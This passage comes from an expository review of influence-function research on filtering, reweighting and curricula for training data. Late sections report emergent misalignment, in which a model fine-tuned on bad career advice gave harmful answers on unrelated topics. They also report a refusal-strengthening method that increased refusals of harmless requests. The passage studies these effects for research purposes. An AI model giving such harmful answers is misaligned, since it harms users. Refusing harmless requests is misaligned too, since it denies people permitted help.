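| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | F1 | 63.97 | 63.06 | 90 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | F1 | 80.17 | 79.72 | 98 |
| Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | Accuracy (%) | 92.61 | 93.15 | 95 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | F1 | 20.55 | 23.52 | 95 |
| Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Accuracy (%) | 95.28 | 95.42 | 90 |
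| Paracrawl | News translation | BLEU | 21.36 | 30.45 | 10 |

Filtering helped more when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Bejan and colleagues suggest that a test set from the same source contains the same systematic errors as the training set, so a model scores higher by reproducing them, and removing outliers brings no visible gain.

The two rows for Natural Questions are the most directly comparable, because they share the same training data and scores. With 90 per cent of the examples kept, F1 fell by 0.9 on Natural Questions and rose by 1.3 on TriviaQA. For each test, Bejan and colleagues reported the best result from three choices of layers, which inflates the gains and makes the losses more convincing.

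The gain of nine BLEU points on Paracrawl is harder to interpret. The model used to score its sentence pairs was trained on clean text from WMT17, a translation competition that also supplied the test set. The score therefore partly measures how much a sentence pair differs from that clean text. Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth may have helped by selecting text similar to the test set as well as by removing errors.

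They also compared natural errors with artificial ones. Experts had checked 205 randomly chosen examples from Natural Questions. None of those with wrong labels were in the top fifth of the self-influence ranking, and most were in the lowest and middle fifths. Examples with a faulty input, such as a passage that doesn't contain the answer, were spread almost evenly over the lower four fifths.

The sample is small. According to the data set's creators, about 16 per cent of its annotations are wrong, which would be about 33 of the 205, and only some of those have a wrong label. If 10 did, chance alone would leave the top fifth without any about 11 per cent of the time. If 30 did, the figure would be about 0.1 per cent. The result rules out a high detection rate but does not show that wrong labels score below average. One possible cause of the result is that many questions in the set correctly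 have no answer. When an annotator overlooks an answer, the resulting example looks just like those correct ones, which would support the wrong label.

Artificial label errors ranked high, but mostly not at the very top. When Bejan and colleagues shuffled the labels of 10 per cent of the examples, 29 per cent of the shuffled examples landed in the top 20 per cent of the ranking and 94 per cent in the top 30 per cent. Deleting the top 20 per cent would therefore miss most of the errors, and about six in seven of the deleted examples would have their original labels. Deleting the top 30 per cent would remove nearly all the errors, but choosing that cut-off requires knowing which labels were shuffled.

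### A learned curriculum instead of a cut-off

Bejan and colleagues avoided choosing a cut-off by dividing the ranked examples into equal buckets and letting an algorithm choose which bucket to train on at each step. The algorithm, a multi-armed bandit method, favours buckets that have given high rewards but keeps trying the others. The reward is either the relative fall in loss after a training step or the similarity between the batch's gradient and a gradient on development data.

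| Data set and measure | All data | Fixed cut-off | Curriculum, 10 buckets | Curriculum, 25 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl, BLEU | 21.36 | 30.45 | 30.45 | 31.38 |
| Natural Questions, F1 | 63.97 | 63.06 | 64.33 | 64.01 |
| Wikipedia comments, F1 | 67.37 | 67.22 | 70.56 | 67.58 |

The curriculum matched or beat the fixed cut-off on all three datasets, although on the Wikipedia comments it lost most of its advantage with 25 buckets instead of 10. On Natural Questions it scored at most 0.4 points higher than training on all the data, and the table doesn't report the variation across repeated runs. The curriculum also needs time to learn. After 10,000 steps on Paracrawl, it was behind the fixed cut-off, with 25.5 BLEU using 10 buckets against 26.8.

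The algorithm's choice of buckets shows that examples with high self-influence called for opposite treatment in different data sets. On Paracrawl, the algorithm soon stopped using the 92 per cent of the data with the highest self-influence, which is close to the best fixed cut-off. On Natural Questions, it tried the high-scoring buckets and quickly dropped them. On the Wikipedia comments, it used the highest-scoring bucket heavily throughout training, and in that experiment it gained most over a filter that deletes those examples. The algorithm could adapt because it had a measure of progress, which self-influence does not provide.

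A flexible schedule alone might have produced the gains. To check this, Bejan and colleagues formed buckets from simpler signs of difficulty, such as passage length or word rarity, on the two question-answering sets. They concluded that self-influence was essential to the improvement.

### Reweighting web text during pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from large amounts of web text without human labels. An outlier there might be garbled text or text on an unusual subject. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, measured the self-influence of both kinds with mT5, a multilingual model. Shuffling the words of English, Hindi and Bengali samples substantially raised their average self-influence. English text from a mismatched domain also scored high, though there may be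 nothing wrong with it.

They then scored a web corpus, removed the highest-scoring samples and trained a new model on the rest. As a control, they trained another model without the lowest-scoring samples. After fine-tuning on English questions only, the model trained on unfiltered text had an F1 of 72.33 on XQuAD, a question-answering test in ten languages. Removing the high-scoring samples raised this to 73.40, and removing the low-scoring ones reduced it to 70.17. The order was the same on all five tests, which is good evidence that high-scoring web text is less useful on average for training a model of this kind.

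Their main method, PRESENCE, deletes nothing. It changes the weights of the gradients within each training step:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\tau s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is a self-influence score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the step. For the first 100,000 steps $\tau = 1$, so a score one standard deviation above the mean gets 2.7 times the average score's weight. For the remaining 900,000 steps $\tau = -1$, and it gets 0.37 times. The idea is that a large gradient indicates something new to learn early in training, but noise once the model knows the language.

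Thakkar and colleagues scored groups of 128 samples instead of single samples to save computation. One garbled passage contributes only 1/128 of its group's average gradient, so the method has little ability to identify individual outliers.

PRESENCE improved every test result for both model sizes, but the largest gains are hard to attribute to it. On XQuAD, the larger model's score rose from 64.15 to 77.78, while the smaller model's rose from 72.92 to 74.12. Without reweighting, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, so its ordinary training may have gone badly, and reweighting could have helped by making training more stable.

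A comparison of weighting orders also casts doubt on noise suppression as the main source of the benefit. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, baseline accuracy was 76.76 per cent after fine-tuning in all the target languages. Favouring high scores throughout raised it to 78.80 per cent, favouring low scores throughout to 79.06, and the two-stage order to 79.48. If the explanation were right, favouring the noisy, high-scoring samples throughout should have lowered accuracy. It did with English-only fine-tuning, where only the two-stage order matched the baseline of 69.98 per cent. Reweighting also made training take 30 per cent longer.

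### Short answers get high scores

When people fine-tune a language model on questions and answers, each training example is a whole answer, and its loss is usually the average over the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer with $T$ tokens therefore has a gradient equal to the mean of $T$ token gradients. If each of these has squared length $a$, and two different ones have an average inner product of $b$, then

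$$\lVert g_z \rVert^2 = b + \frac{a-b}{T}.$$

Averaging the loss over tokens gives long answers shorter gradients, because token gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. If each token gradient has squared length $a = 1$ and each pair has dot product $b = 0.05$, the squared length of the averaged gradient is 1 for an answer of one token, 0.145 for ten tokens and 0.06 for a hundred. A correct answer of "No" can therefore score higher than a page of faulty reasoning. Summing the losses instead multiplies the squared length by $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. The three scores become 1, 14.5 and 595, so the bias then favours long answers.

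*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found this negative correlation between gradient length and answer length when selecting fine-tuning data. The correlation made its influence scores favour short answers, and the models trained on the selected data did markedly worse. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports the same correlation at every checkpoint of a LLaMA2-7B model, measured on 1,000 held-out examples.

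*In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that gradient length falls roughly in proportion to $1/\log T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. From 10 tokens to 1,000, gradient length would shrink to a third, and self-influence without curvature, which is the squared gradient length, would shrink to a ninth. If token gradients were independent, self-influence would shrink to a hundredth, so the gradients of an answer's tokens must share much of their direction. The paper suggests that longer answers contain a larger fraction of unimportant tokens, which add little to the gradient.

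Xia and colleagues correct the bias by using the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which ignores their norms. This would give every example the same self-influence, as would Hammoudeh and Lowd's unit-norm gradients. Comparing answers only with others of similar length would remove most of the bias and keep the ranking useful.

Ignoring gradient length can also bias the results towards very short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues searched for the pretraining sentences that most influenced a model's knowledge of facts, 22 per cent of the top-ten sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date. They attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

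### Harmful to which behaviour?

Self-influence has a more basic limit that correcting for length does not remove, which is that it does not measure harm to any particular behaviour. Estimating how removing an example affects a behaviour requires a number that measures the behaviour, and the gradient of that number replaces $g_{z'}$ in the influence formula. Self-influence uses the example's own gradient there instead. Removing one example could make a language model worse at arithmetic and better at medicine, and the self-influence score would not reveal either effect. It also would not reveal whether removing the 13 from the one-number model raises or lowers the held-out loss.

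Preference data, in which someone has marked the better of two answers, illustrate the difference between harmful and mislabelled examples. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on the most difficult examples lowered performance. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40 per cent did not repair the damage, although it should have helped if wrong labels were the main cause. So the examples were harmful to that model even though they were not mostly mislabelled.

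*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used influence functions to estimate which preference examples most harmed accuracy on a validation set. Removing the 10 per cent ranked most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5 per cent.

### Influence on a chosen behaviour

Three studies from late 2026 apply the same approach to language models, but they measure influence on a chosen behaviour and do not test self-influence.

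In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject makes a model give harmful answers about other subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. To define the behaviour, they collected the model's answers to 44 test questions, had another model grade them for alignment with human values, and weighted each answer's gradient by its grade relative to the other answers to the same question. Each training example's influence then estimates how much it contributes to the harmful answers.

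After training on all the bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing the 20 per cent of examples with the highest influence lowered this to about 40 per cent, while removing a random 20 per cent barely changed it. Removing poorly chosen examples could also raise the rate, so it is risky to filter without checking the model's behaviour afterwards.

The small effect of random removal suggests that the examples affect the model in much the same way, like the many wolves labelled "husky". Each would then have a small leave-one-out effect even though the data set as a whole is harmful. Paulo and colleagues found that neither an example's training loss nor its length predicted its influence well. Loss is closely related to self-influence, so this is an indirect reason to doubt that self-influence would find the most harmful examples.

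Recognising bad advice was also a different task from finding the examples that contributed most to misalignment. When half of the training examples were good advice, a safety classifier called WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.71 per cent for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence scores reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

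The most influential examples differed between models. For bad advice about cars, the rank correlation between most models' scores was 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Between training runs of the same model, it was 0.75 to 0.85. OLMo's own scores were the most effective for filtering OLMo's data. Harmfulness in this sense depends on both the example and the model. Similarly, self-influence rankings in Bejan and colleagues' experiments were more stable across seeds than across architectures.

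Deletion may be the wrong remedy even when the scores find the right examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, the tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer. In four language models, deleting the supposedly harmful examples or doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful ones had weak and inconsistent effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples. Keeping the questions and replacing the answers with suitable abstentions worked much better, although it changed only 2.5 per cent of the data. It also worked better than rewriting the same number of random examples.

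Luo and colleagues also strengthened safety refusals in OLMo2-7B by rewriting the answers to the examples with the most helpful influence. The model's score on one test of harmful requests rose from 0.792 to 0.880, compared with 0.795 when random examples were rewritten. But its score on XSTest, where a lower score means more refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Defining harm by a single named behaviour can therefore be too narrow, because improving that behaviour can make the model less useful in other ways.

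The reason an example is influential is also easy to misread. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any of the sentences that had a certain property. Where only the first model learned the property, they checked whether the removed sentences had the highest influence scores. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten had the right construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, although a keyword search found the right sentences every time.

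In the models trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the ten most influential sentences for a fact mentioned both halves of it, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Most of the top ten therefore didn't state the fact, though they may still have helped, for instance by making "France" a more likely answer in general.
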